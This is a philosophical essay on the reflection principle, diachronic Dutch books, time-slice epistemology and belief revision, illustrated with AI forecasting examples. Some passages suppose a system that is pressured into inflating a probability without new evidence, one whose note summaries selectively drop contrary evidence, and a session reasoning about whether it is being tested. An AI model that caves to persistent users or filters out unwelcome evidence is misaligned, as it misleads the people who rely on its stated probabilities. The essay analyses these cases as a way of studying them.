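Few philosophers accept reflection as a general rule. *Superconditioning* (2024) points out that in many of the problem cases, credences can change through forgetting, manipulation or misinformation rather than in response to new evidence.

Maher's main example is a man who is sure that he can't drive safely after ten drinks. He is also sure that after ten drinks he would be certain that he could. Reflection requires him, while sober, to be certain that his drunken opinion would be correct. If he also knows that he will have ten drinks tonight, perhaps against his will, he must now be certain that he will be able to drive home safely.

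In another of Maher's examples, a bookmaker offers a bet on the toss of a fair coin. The bettor may choose heads or tails, and will win $1 if right and lose $2 if wrong. This is a bad bet, so the bettor declines. But a free and harmless drug would make them certain of one result or the other, with equal chances of each. If they satisfy reflection, they must believe now that whichever result they become certain of will happen, so they expect to make $1 by taking the drug and betting. The drug has no connection to the coin, however, so the expected result is 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2, a loss of 50 cents. Since satisfying reflection would make the bettor expect a profit from this losing plan, reflection can't be a general requirement of rationality.

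Reflection can fail even when nothing distorts the later self's reasoning. In a case from William Talbott, which Mahtani adapts in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, a woman is eating spaghetti and is practically certain of it. She suspects that she will later forget this dinner. If she does, she will remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten, and will give 0.10 to having had it that night. Her later self would be reasoning well from what she remembered. But with the plate in front of her, she shouldn't conclude that, if she later forgets, there is only a 10% chance that she is eating spaghetti now.

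Ulysses is the example in van Fraassen's title. He believes that steering toward the rocks would be disastrous, but expects to believe, once he hears the sirens, that it would bring peace and happiness. He keeps his current opinion and has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't act on the later one.

An AI system could be in a similar position before a conversation. Suppose a user wants to hear that ratification is likely, and the system knows from logs of earlier conversations that such users often persuade it through repetition. It currently gives ratification 0.40. It thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it will end the conversation at 0.80 without having heard anything new, and a 0.5 chance that it will end at 0.40. Its expected later credence is 0.60. If those expectations are correct, it can satisfy reflection only by moving to 0.60 now, halfway to 0.80, before the user has typed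 anything. Maher gives a human example, in which a man called Persi has no idea how a coin will land but is so persuasive that anyone who talks to him comes to believe him.

### Van Fraassen's defense

Van Fraassen keeps the principle at full strength. In the 1995 article, he argues that each supposed counterexample fails in one of two ways, depending on whether the agent will still control its opinions.

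Where the agent will be in control, van Fraassen appeals to its integrity. Suppose a scientist who isn't a materialist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks it would be wrong for the scientist to predict his own conversion as he might predict that his hair will turn grey. He should instead resolve to change his mind only for good reasons. Such a resolution can be realistic. People with chilblains can learn to predict rain from the pain, and when their condition gets worse they wait for a stronger pain before predicting it. They notice the inclination to expect rain without automatically accepting it as their opinion.

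If the effect is too strong for that, van Fraassen says the later state isn't an opinion. A person who will be dead or in a coma at the later time will have no opinions then, so they can't violate reflection with respect to that time. He extends this to someone who talks in their sleep or repeats what a hypnotist has planted. Their words express no considered judgment, so the principle doesn't require anyone to trust them.

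The persistent user is a good test of this defense. On the integrity side, the system could treat its own rising number as the chilblain sufferers treat their pain, and discount any increase that came without new information. If its training has left it unable to do this, the 0.80 it types at the end of the conversation would be a stated probability with no credence behind it. That is possible, but it lets a defender protect the principle from any apparent counterexample by denying that the later answer was an opinion. Van Fraassen admits that there is a slippery slope here, with drink, fatigue and infatuation somewhere along it. Maher finds it desperate to say that a man who thinks he can drive after ten drinks has become a different person, and saying that he has no view is not much more plausible.

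Van Fraassen also objects that Maher's drinker is unrealistic, because nobody can be sure that drink will make them overconfident rather than gloomy. Errors whose direction can't be foreseen are compatible with reflection. This reply is less helpful for language models, because a developer can run the same conversation with a persistent user a thousand times and measure how often the model gives in. The direction of its error may be entirely predictable.

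He handles forgetting differently. He suggests that someone asked a year from now about breakfast on a particular day should say that they know roughly how often they ate croissants at the time but have no opinion about that day. Having no opinion leaves the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1 open, which includes today's near-certainty. This seems a sensible answer for a person, but a forecasting system that has to give a single number for every question can't give it.

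### Learning and other changes of mind

Maher thinks the counterexamples are real, but that reflection is right about learning. He proposes that to regard a possible change in one's credences as learning is to satisfy reflection with respect to that change. If Persi can make the coin land as he likes and will truthfully say how, then someone who expects to be certain of heads after asking him already believes that heads will come up in that case, so they expect to learn something from him. If Persi is only a smooth talker, they expect to become certain without learning anything.

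The cause of a change in opinion doesn't settle whether the person regards it as learning. Someone who believed that a benevolent genie would make the coin agree with whatever the drug made them think would regard taking the drug as a way of learning the result. This makes the reflection principle hard to repair. Richard Jeffrey had suggested restricting it to "reasonable" changes of opinion. Maher replies that if "reasonable" means having the right sort of cause, such as testimony and not drugs, there will still be counterexamples. If it means that the agent regards the change as learning, nobody could violate the restricted principle.

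Maher defends a rule about actions rather than credences. Other things being equal, an agent does no better by bringing about a change in credence that violates reflection than by bringing about one that satisfies it, and may do worse. The coin drug is a simple case where the agent does worse. But other things aren't always equal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Persi knows how the coin will land, and that after talking to him the bettor will be completely certain of whatever he said. Only a credence of 0.9 is warranted, but talking to him is still worth an expected 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, while not talking to him is worth nothing.

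The persistent user may be like this second Persi. If the user has followed the negotiations for years, the system would do best to find out what the user knows and change its credence only as far as that supports. If it can't avoid overreacting, it may still be better off listening than learning nothing.

### The dispute over the Dutch book

If someone can reasonably violate reflection, the Dutch book argument against violators must be flawed, and the same flaw might undermine the very similar argument for conditionalization. Maher thinks both arguments fail, because an agent who looks ahead will decline the first bets. Others have tried to reject one argument and keep the other.

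In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes a contradiction is incoherent, but a person can coherently believe that they believe one. They may be wrong about themselves, but what they think could be true. Briggs holds that an agent who fails to conditionalize is incoherent, while an agent who violates reflection may only suspect that it will fail to conditionalize.

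Briggs supports the distinction with a "suppositional test", which checks whether the bets an agent actually accepts would lose money in every situation compatible with its evidence. Suppose that the system in the Dutch book turns out not to be at 0.9 tomorrow, so that it has made only today's two trades. If its credence had been 0.9 after all and it had made only those trades, the sale at 0.60 would stand and the side bet would pay. The system would then be 0.75 ahead if parliament refused to ratify and 0.25 behind if it ratified. Because its bets don't lose in every situation, the test classifies it as a self-doubter. The committee's decision is part of the half-hearted system's evidence on Friday, so the test considers only situations in which the committee made that decision, and the system loses in all of them.

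Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that the test also counts some self-doubters as incoherent. Suppose that the woman who may forget her spaghetti will know her own later credence, perhaps because someone will offer her a bet on the dinner and she will notice how she responds. Her later credence is then part of her evidence, so the test no longer covers situations in which it is different, and she again faces a sure loss. Yet her worry about her memory was reasonable without this self-knowledge, and it's hard to see how adding it could make the worry incoherent. Such self-knowledge would be quite ordinary for an AI system that records its answers.

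Briggs accepted this consequence in correspondence, on the grounds that a fully coherent agent would be certain that it was going to conditionalize. Mahtani thinks this sets the standard too high. She imagines someone watching a chess game who hears from a master that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly and correctly works out which player it is, but isn't completely sure of the reasoning. It would be strange to call this person incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the two Dutch book arguments either both succeed or both fail.

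In later work, Mahtani proposed a new understanding of Dutch books on which the argument for reflection does fail. On this understanding, as Rescorla explains it, the bets must lose money even if one changes the meanings of all their non-logical words, including those that describe the agent's later credence. Rescorla agrees with the conclusion but rejects the reasoning, because people bet on what a sentence means, and changing the meaning changes the bet.

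Rescorla's own objection, that the bookmaker must never be wrong about the later credence, applies directly to the example above. If the system's credence is 0.9 and the bookmaker wrongly believes that it isn't, he doesn't come back, and the system makes 0.75 if parliament refuses to ratify. Briggs's test includes the same winnings, but here the system could actually receive them. Rescorla also denies that agents always know their own credences. A defense lawyer, for example, may think it very likely that his client is guilty and yet convince himself that he doesn't think so. This counts against the reply that the system knows its own credence and that it's only fair to let the bookmaker know it too.

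He also shows that if an agent obeys the probability rules and conditionalizes on whatever it becomes certain of, even if this is false, no bookmaker who shares its evidence can guarantee it a loss with any set of bets. This holds whether or not the agent satisfies reflection. His Dutch book against other rules for revising credences still works under these conditions.

This defense fits AI systems less well than it fits people. Perhaps nobody knows what credence a system holds, but anyone with access to its log knows exactly what probabilities it stated, and if it trades at those probabilities, a bookmaker needs to know nothing else. Rescorla grants, for the sake of argument, that a Dutch book might succeed against agents who have perfect access to their own credences and rule out any failure of that access, but this doesn't worry him because no such agents exist. A forecasting agent with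 a complete log comes closer than any human, at least for its published numbers. Even then, the possibility of a sure loss wouldn't give it a reason to trust the 0.80 that a persistent user will later get it to state, because it could decline today's trades and keep its 0.40.

### When to trust a later self

Philosophers often keep a restricted version of reflection for cases where the agent gains information. Briggs's "Qualified Reflection" requires an agent to obey reflection only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. This excludes misinformation, because the evidence must be true, and drink, drugs and forgetting, because they don't change credences by conditionalizing. Put less strictly, an agent should defer to a later self that it expects to have more evidence and to handle it well.

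Hardly any real agent can be certain of that, but the effect of partial trust is easy to calculate. Suppose the system thinks that if its credence in ratification is 0.90 on Friday, there is an 80% chance that it got there by reading new evidence correctly and a 20% chance that a user wore it down. In the first case ratification is 90% likely, and in the second it is still 40% likely. Its Monday credence, conditional on being at 0.90 on Friday, should then be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80. The more the system doubts how it would reach 0.90, the closer this figure should be to 0.40.

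This affects what a user can conclude from asking a system on Monday what probability it expects to give on Friday. If it gives 0.40 on Monday but expects to give 0.60 on average on Friday, the problem may be with either answer. If it expects reliable news to raise the number, it should raise Monday's answer. If it expects someone to pressure it, Monday's answer may be fine, and Friday's will need checking.

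An agent that has forgotten evidence should defer to its earlier self. Spohn (2023) treats reflection as a forward-looking principle and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting and other unfavorable changes. The woman at dinner has no reason to defer to a later self who has forgotten the spaghetti, but if that later self finds the meal recorded in her diary, she should believe the diary. A forecasting agent that can no longer access the documents it read on Monday has a similar reason to take seriously the probability it logged then.

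## The argument that only present evidence counts

A woman who reads in her diary that she had spaghetti for dinner should believe it because whoever wrote the entry saw the meal. A friend's diary would be just as good if the friend had been at the table. Time-slice Bayesians generalize from cases like this. They hold that only present evidence counts, so an earlier opinion gets no authority from having been one's own. Sarah Moss defended such a view in her 2015 article "Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy". According to *Don't Stop Believing*, a paper that takes the opposite side, she considers it naive to read conditionalization as a rule connecting credences at two different times.

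### No special weight for one's own opinion

Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, first explains why consistency over time seems valuable. People mostly store their conclusions and forget the evidence. Christensen believes that India has more people than the United States, but he can't remember how he learned it. If he gave up every belief whose source he had forgotten, he would lose most of what he knows. Keeping earlier beliefs therefore preserves learning. But if that is the reason to keep them, it shouldn't matter whether he or someone else did the learning.

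To test this, Christensen imagines a "belief-downloader". The device scans two people's brains until it finds a claim about fish on which they disagree, replaces the user's belief with the other person's, and switches off. It makes sense to use the device if the other person is a professional ichthyologist, but not if they know less than the user. If the other person is exactly as well informed, Christensen thinks it makes no difference whether one uses it. If the user's own belief deserved extra weight just for being the user's own, that would be a reason not to use the device, and he finds no such reason. The user doesn't know in advance which belief will be replaced, so this indifference can't be due to a specific doubt about that belief.

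He concludes that one's present opinions deserve no special status merely for being one's own, and calls this the Principle of Epistemic Impartiality. People rely mostly on their own beliefs only because those are the ones they have access to. The principle concerns only accuracy, so someone escaping from a burning building can still have good practical reasons not to reconsider the route.

Christensen restricts the device to isolated facts, such as a memorized number of trout species, because replacing a belief that is connected to many others would make the user's beliefs inconsistent. Forecasts are rarely isolated in this way. If a system adopted another forecaster's 0.60 probability of ratification but kept its own probabilities for the committee's vote and what would follow, it might break the rules of probability. That gives it a reason to keep its own number or to change the others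 too, but the reason is that the probabilities it holds at any one time should be consistent with each other.

Another argument for the time-slice view comes from puzzles about identity. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, describes a machine that scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her, and creates one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Conditionalization requires people to follow their own earlier conditional probabilities, so we can't use it to determine whether the woman's credences bind the duplicate in Los Angeles without first settling that dispute. Hedden thinks the duplicate's evidence is enough to determine what she should believe.

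Hedden also uses a case from Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin decides whether a traveler reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. Travelers who come by sea have their memories replaced on arrival with false memories of the mountains. A traveler who comes by the mountains is certain of the route on the way, but after arriving has the same memories they would have if they had come by sea. Hedden thinks their credence that they came by the mountains should then fall to 0.5. Conditionalization would keep it near 1, because the traveler has learned nothing new about the route.

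### Changing one's mind every hour

If the same evidence permits several credences, the time-slice view seems to permit too much. Suppose the evidence on the treaty allows any credence from 0.40 to 0.60. A system could answer 0.40 at nine o'clock, 0.60 at ten and 0.40 at eleven. Each answer would be permissible when the system gave it, and without a rule connecting them, nothing seems wrong with the sequence. But a bookmaker could buy a ratification contract from the system at 0.40 and sell it back an hour later at 0.60, making 0.20 each time.

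Hedden isn't worried that the two time-slices lose money between them. He compares them to the prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Each acts sensibly and they lose together, much like Christensen's couple. But Hedden does think something is wrong with a physicist who changes his favorite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence, so he needs an explanation that doesn't rest on the lost money.

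His preferred explanation is Uniqueness, the claim that a body of total evidence supports exactly one rational state of opinion. In the simplest version, there is a single rational probability function P that assigns every claim a probability before any evidence comes in. An agent with total evidence E should then have credence P(H | E) in a claim H. If the system has the same evidence at nine and at ten but gives different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

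Uniqueness also explains why conditionalization usually looks right. If the total evidence grows from E₁ to E₁ and E₂ together, the rational credence changes from P(H | E₁) to P(H | E₁ and E₂), which is what conditionalizing the first credence on E₂ would give. The agent doesn't need the earlier credence, because it could calculate the later one directly from P and its total evidence. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, calls this general strategy an error theory. Its supporters explain away the apparent need for rules that span time by offering rules for single times that give much the same results.

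This reply requires a starting point that nobody can specify. Rudolf Carnap tried to derive one from formal rules and failed. Giving equal probability to every possibility doesn't work either, because the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. Ratification gets a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are that parliament ratifies or doesn't, but 1/3 if they are that it ratifies, rejects or postpones. Hedden replies that the right starting point may depend on judgments about simplicity and explanatory power that no short list of formulas captures.

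Uniqueness also implies that when two people with the same total evidence disagree, at least one of them is less than ideally rational. This seems harsh on jurors who disagree about a verdict. Hedden answers that jurors rarely have the same total evidence, since they bring different background knowledge to the trial, and that people can fall short of the ideal without being unreasonable in the ordinary sense.

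When simplicity and explanatory power conflict and there is no correct way to weigh them, he recommends adopting the whole range of credences instead of picking one. In the treaty example, the rational state would be the range from 0.40 to 0.60. This doesn't help a system that must state a single number. It could hold the same range all morning while its stated probability moved back and forth between 0.40 and 0.60, so the objection still applies to stated probabilities even if it no longer applies to credences.

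Easwaran and Stern doubt that objective standards of this kind could help real groups to coordinate, because people have only an imperfect grasp of them. An evaluator of AI forecasts has the same difficulty. If Uniqueness is true, a system that gives two different answers to one question on the same evidence has made a mistake, but the evaluator can't tell from the answers alone which one is wrong.

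Hedden also mentions a reply that doesn't need Uniqueness, which is that an agent should not, at any moment, have a policy or disposition to abandon its current credences for others without reason. The half-hearted system would break this rule, but a system that simply answered 0.55 on Friday, without having had any such policy or disposition, would not.

### Defenses of rules that span time

*Don't Stop Believing* presents a man with strong views on whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them, but then involuntarily loses all memory of it and remains as confident as before. His beliefs now fit his remaining evidence. The paper treats this as an ordinary case of irrationality, which only a rule that spans time can explain. Its other example is a woman whose beliefs change at random every minute, so that she says she comes from Orlando, then Paris,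 then Guelph. If her beliefs are rational at each moment, the time-slice view implies that she is ideally rational.

Hedden accepts verdicts of this sort. He thinks that ignoring evidence one still has is irrational, but that losing evidence, even selectively and because of a bias, is only unfortunate. This seems defensible as an assessment of the belief, but much less so as an assessment of the person. A forecasting agent might shorten its notes whenever they get too long, and its summaries might tend to leave out evidence against ratification. Its final probability may fit the remaining notes perfectly, but anyone deciding whether to use the agent would still want to know about the summaries. A rise in its probability with no new evidence would be a useful warning.

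*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends the narrower claim that a theory of rationality needs at least one rule for reasoning over time, namely that agents should fill in the details of their partial plans.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends the more general principle that, roughly, one shouldn't revise a belief in response to information that one rationally considered irrelevant to it beforehand. He imagines someone who builds an exact copy of their own body and surroundings. Once the copy exists, both have the same apparent memories. If only present evidence counts, and that evidence is the same for both, the original should become unsure whether they are the copy, and so whether they ever went to school. Yet the original knew all along that the copy would exist and never considered it a reason for doubt. Before the copying,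 a bookmaker could sell them a contract for $0.90 that pays $1 if they went to school, then buy it back afterwards for $0.60.

A time-slice philosopher can say that the original has lost information, and that losing information is often harmful. Schwarz replies that the loss is avoidable, because the original could remain confident. He admits that most of his examples are far-fetched and that the time-slice view may give sensible results in ordinary life.

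### The earlier number as testimony

An earlier probability can still count as evidence on the time-slice view. Hedden replaces the reflection principle with a rule for using such evidence, which he calls Expert Deference. An expert, in his sense, has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. Your credence in H should be n on the supposition that such an expert has a credence of n in H. The expert can be a meteorologist, your later self or your earlier self.

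Suppose the public record supports a probability of 0.40 for ratification. On Monday, one run of a system read both that record and a leaked count of how legislators intended to vote, and it logged 0.80. By Friday the leak has disappeared from the web, and the log doesn't describe what the leak contained. Friday's run should still answer 0.80 if there has been no other news and it treats the earlier run's reading of the leak as correct.

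Now suppose that on Thursday a small party in the governing coalition announced that it would vote against the treaty. The announcement is half as likely if parliament will ratify as if it won't. Each run now has evidence that the other lacks, so Monday's run is no longer an expert in Hedden's sense, but Friday's run can still combine the two by updating the logged 0.80 on the announcement. That probability corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 for ratification, which the announcement halves to 2 to 1, or 0.67. If Friday's run ignored the log, it would start from 0.40, or odds of 2 to 3, and end at 1 to 3, or 0.25.

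This calculation assumes that, given what parliament will do, the contents of the leak make the party's announcement no more or less likely. If so, a system that remembered the leak and conditionalized on the announcement would also reach 0.67. But on the time-slice view, the logged 0.80 would deserve the same weight if it came from a rival company's equally reliable forecaster who had seen the same documents.

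An earlier number adds much less when all the evidence behind it is still available. Suppose Monday's and Friday's runs have the same documents and no others. Friday's run would give 0.40 without the documents and gives 0.70 after reading them. If it then finds that Monday's run also logged 0.70, it should stay at 0.70. Treating the log as independent evidence would count the documents twice. Moving from 0.40 to 0.70 multiplies the odds by 3.5, and multiplying by 3.5 again would bring them to about 8.2 to 1, a probability of 0.89. Hedden makes the general point with two witnesses, Alice and Bob. Bob's testimony adds little if he believes it only because Alice told him.

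The earlier number still has a little value if the runs are fallible. Suppose ten Friday runs on the same documents average 0.70, and Monday's single run gave 0.48. If all eleven are equally reliable and their errors are independent, it is reasonable to average them to reduce readout noise, which gives 0.68. Monday's run gets a weight of one-eleventh, the same as each of the others. Averaging does not correct a misreading that all the runs share, which is a serious limitation when they all use the same model.

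### Sessions, copies and successors

Christensen and Hedden wrote about people, but their arguments also apply to systems whose identity over time is unclear. The simplest case is a system with no memory between sessions. If Monday's probability and documents aren't available in Friday's session, then on the time-slice view the system should answer from what is available. *Don't Stop Believing* suggests that an agent's evidence includes everything it has ever received. By that standard, Friday's answer is faulty if it doesn't reflect Monday's documents, but only if the same agent took part in both sessions.

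Easwaran and Stern excuse time-slices that can't coordinate, though they add that someone who expects to forget may have good reason to take notes. An AI system's operator usually decides whether it keeps notes, so it seems fairer to blame the operator when there are none. If someone might have rewritten the notes, a system that reads them later is in a similar position to the traveler in Shangri La, and shouldn't trust them just because they appear to be its own.

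Parallel copies of a model raise a similar issue at a single time. If two copies read the same documents and answer 0.40 and 0.55, Uniqueness implies that at least one is wrong, but it would imply the same about models from two competing companies. Whether the copies contradict themselves depends on whether they are one agent or two. As Hedden notes in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, it is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its negation, but not for two agents to hold one belief each, and it can be unclear which is the case. He proposes that there are vastly more agents than people might have thought.

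Easwaran and Stern's test is whether the copies share a goal and can coordinate, so whether they work together matters more. Two copies that manage one client's money could make bets that together lose money whatever happens, while copies that serve unrelated clients have little reason to agree.

Schwarz's duplicates are also less far-fetched for software. Suppose a session is 0.99 confident that it is serving a real customer, and developers then copy the whole conversation into a test environment, as the session knew they would. Under Schwarz's principle, the original should stay at 0.99, while the view that only present evidence counts suggests about 0.50. But the copy has the same text and model, so it will probably answer 0.99 too. If the original is serving a customer, the two answers then have an average Brier score of 0.49, compared with 0.25 if both sessions answer 0.50. Staying at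 0.99 keeps the original accurate but makes the two sessions less accurate on average, so a developer who cares about every session's answers has a reason to reject that policy.

A new model version may read its predecessor's log. Conditionalization is a rule for a single agent, so it applies only if the two versions count as the same agent. On the time-slice view, they needn't be, and the weight of the old figures depends on what the predecessor had read and how well it read it. A weaker model that saw the leaked count may deserve more weight on ratification than a stronger one that didn't. If both versions have the same documents and the successor reads them better, the old figures add little, including the predecessor's 0.70 for ratification conditional on committee approval. The successor should still check whether the predecessor noticed anything the successor missed. If it finds nothing,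 it can answer 0.55 after the committee approves.

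## Rational changes of mind without new outside evidence

A system could also move from 0.70 to 0.55 just by thinking longer about the documents it already had. Conditionalization doesn't cover this because it assumes a reasoner that sees every consequence of its beliefs, has listed every hypothesis and knows exactly what it has learned. When one of these assumptions fails, a system can have good reason to change a probability in a way its earlier probabilities didn't specify.

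### Working out an answer

Suppose someone asks a system whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The system hasn't calculated the digit, so it says 0.10. It then calculates the digit and moves to 1 or 0. This seems reasonable, but the rules of probability don't allow the 0.10. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every claim implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal Bayesian would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

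In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues use this digit to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Someone may not know what a computer will output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, or because they know the program and the input but haven't worked out the result. Thinking can reveal the digit, but not how the coin landed.

I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950, and he proposed a weaker form of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested that people have to respect a logical relation only once they know about it. This fits well with the betting argument, since a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always win money from a system that assigns 0.10, but only because he has information the system lacks. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, extend the point to computing power.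 If an agent can't solve a certain class of hard problems, the fact that it would lose to a bookmaker who can solve them proves little.

Hacking's suggestion doesn't settle what probability the system should state before it does the calculation. An answer of 0.60 seems much worse than 0.10, but the system doesn't know of any logical relation that 0.60 would violate.

Garrabrant and colleagues fill this gap with an imaginary stock market. Shares in mathematical claims work like the contracts in the betting argument, with the reasoner's probability as the price. Each day, a slow process of deduction publishes more theorems, and computer programs called traders buy and sell shares. Roughly, the reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its trades grows no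 faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

If the reasoner kept pricing claims like "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 0.15, a trader could sell one share in each. About one share in ten would pay out, so the trader would make about 0.05 per share on average, and its profits would keep growing. If the price stayed at 0.05, a buyer would profit in the same way. The price therefore has to settle near 0.10 if no efficient method predicts the digits. Traders also keep prices at any given time roughly consistent with each other. If the reasoner can recognize that two claims about a program's output exclude each other, their prices can't keep adding up to more than 1, even if nobody has run the program.

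A reasoner that meets the criterion also has a version of the martingale property:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)]

Here n is today, m is a later day, and E is the reasoner's expected value. φₙ is the nth claim in a list that a program can generate efficiently, and the two sides get closer as n grows. If the reasoner gives a claim about a digit a probability of 0.10 and expects to have calculated the digit by day m, its expected later probability is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10. It knows that its probability will change a great deal, but not in which direction.

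Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a "self-trust" theorem, which keeps a form of the reflection principle. On the assumption that it will later consider a claim more than 95% likely, the reasoner now gives the claim a probability of at least about 95%, even if its current probability without that assumption is low.

The theorem has to be approximate because some claims are about the reasoner itself. One example is the claim "your later probability for this claim will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, the claim is false, so a reasoner that assumes this should consider the claim very unlikely. The original reflection principle would require a probability of 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this conflict by blurring the threshold. A reasoner that assumes only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5 gives the claim a probability of roughly 0.5.

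These guarantees apply only in the long run, which may be very long, and they imply little about any one claim at a given time. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm also uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about, and they consider it impractical. But the theory suggests a standard for large sets of questions. If a system gives 0.10 to each of a thousand such claims and then calculates the answers, about a hundred of the claims should be true. If three hundred are true, its average probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.30, and it could have learned to expect the rise.

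A system can rarely calculate the answer to a forecasting question, but reasoning can still change its forecast. Suppose that on Friday the treaty system rereads parliament's rules, which it also had on Monday, and realizes that abstentions count as votes against. It lowers its probability from 0.70 to 0.55. No news story explains the change. On Hedden's Uniqueness view, Monday's 0.70 was a mistake, because the evidence already supported 0.55. But 0.70 may still have been a sensible answer for a system with limited time. The user can check whether abstentions count as votes against, whereas a change due to readout noise has no reason to check.

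### A suspect nobody had considered

Suppose a system is helping with a murder investigation and gives three suspects probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It then realizes that a fourth person had a key to the house, and gives that person a probability of 0.2. One natural response is to multiply the old probabilities by 0.8, which makes them 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The ratios between the original suspects' probabilities stay the same.

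This rule is called reverse Bayesianism, because conditionalizing would undo the change. If the system learned that the fourth suspect had a perfect alibi, it would divide the remaining probabilities by 0.8 and return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Conditionalization can't add the fourth suspect, because it only moves probability between possibilities already on the list, and the system had no conditional probabilities for a suspect it hadn't thought of.

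The system might still have foreseen the direction of the change, since a new suspect can only take probability away from the others as a group. If it knows that investigations like this often turn up new people, it should reserve some probability for "someone else". It could have started with 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16 for the three suspects and 0.20 in reserve. Identifying the fourth suspect would then move the reserve to that person and leave the other figures unchanged. The reserve removes the foreseeable change, but it doesn't give the system a full plan for responding to evidence, because on Monday the system can't say what a muddy boot would imply about someone it hasn't thought of.

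Fixed ratios are hard to defend when the new hypothesis competes with one of the old ones more than with the rest. Suppose the main evidence against the first suspect is that a witness saw a tall man drive away in the suspect's family car, and the fourth suspect is his equally tall brother. The brother's 0.2 should then come mostly from the first suspect. If all of it does, the four probabilities are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first suspect is no longer more likely than the second. The witness's statement hasn't changed, but the system now sees that it fits the brother just as well.

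Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) proposes a more flexible rule, extended Bayesianism. In his example, a patient may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that his test results rule out one of them. The patient had never heard of the variants, so he had assigned them no probabilities and couldn't simply conditionalize. Under Piermont's rule, he first divides C's 1/4 between the two variants, leaving A and B unchanged, and then conditionalizes as usual. If he gives each variant 1/8, ruling one out leaves a total of 7/8, and rescaling gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C.

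A is still twice as likely as B, because the doctor's news didn't count against any part of either. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide C. A's probability will rise to almost 2/3 if the patient thinks nearly all cases of C are the excluded variant, and stay close to 1/2 if he thinks hardly any are. Someone checking his answers could therefore require A to be twice as likely as B and to have a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, but couldn't insist on 4/7.

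The same approach can handle the brothers. If the system's first hypothesis meant "the tall man in the family's car", the system now splits that hypothesis's 0.5 into 0.3 for one brother and 0.2 for the other, and the remaining suspects keep their probabilities. Which ratios should stay fixed depends on what the original hypotheses covered, and a label such as "the first suspect" may not make that clear.

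Sometimes unforeseen evidence affects every hypothesis at once. Suppose investigators discover that the victim died a day earlier than everyone had assumed. The system had never considered this, and any of the suspects could have committed the murder on the earlier day. Piermont calls such a discovery a paradigm shift. Piermont's rule then allows any new probabilities, except that a hypothesis that had zero probability must stay at zero. If the first suspect's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the user can't tell from the old figures whether the fall was justified and has to look at the alibis for the earlier day.

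### Evidence that is hard to interpret

A system may also be unsure what it has learned. Suppose the treaty system listens to the committee's vote over a bad audio connection. It comes to think that approval is 80% likely, but can't identify any specific evidence it is now certain of. Richard Jeffrey generalized conditionalization for such cases, as Brian Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990). The system keeps its earlier conditional probabilities and weights them by the new probabilities of approval and refusal, so it should give ratification 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58. This works only if the audio affects its view of ratification solely through its view of the vote. Monday's figures still determine the probability of ratification given the 80%, but they don't show whether the audio justified the 80%.

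Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that if evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it's rational to be unsure how to respond to it, a rational person can predict which way their credence will move.

In Dorst's main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. For example, "P_A_ET" can be completed as PLANET, but "P_G_ER" has no solution. A fair coin decides whether she gets a string that has a solution, so her credence that it has one starts at 0.50. If there is a word, she has a 50% chance of finding it. On the standard Bayesian account, her credence moves to 1 if she finds a word and to 1/3 if she doesn't. But Dorst thinks that a string with a solution may also look subtly like a word, and that Haley can respond to this without being sure she has noticed it. In his model, when there is a word that she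 fails to find, her rational credence is 2/3.

| | Chance | Standard credence | Dorst's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Word, not found | 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Word, found | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average credence | | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Expected Brier score | | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Haley can expect her credence to rise from 0.50 to 0.58 on average, which violates the martingale property. Yet her expected Brier score is better than on the standard account, and much better than the 0.25 she would get by staying at 0.50. Her credence moves further toward the truth when there is a word than when there isn't, because only finding a word settles the question.

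By Dorst's test, a revision is rational if the earlier self would let the later self make any decision on its behalf. He shows that if people can always be certain which credences are rational for them, a revision passes this test only if it satisfies reflection. If they can't always be certain, a revision can pass the test even though its direction was foreseeable.

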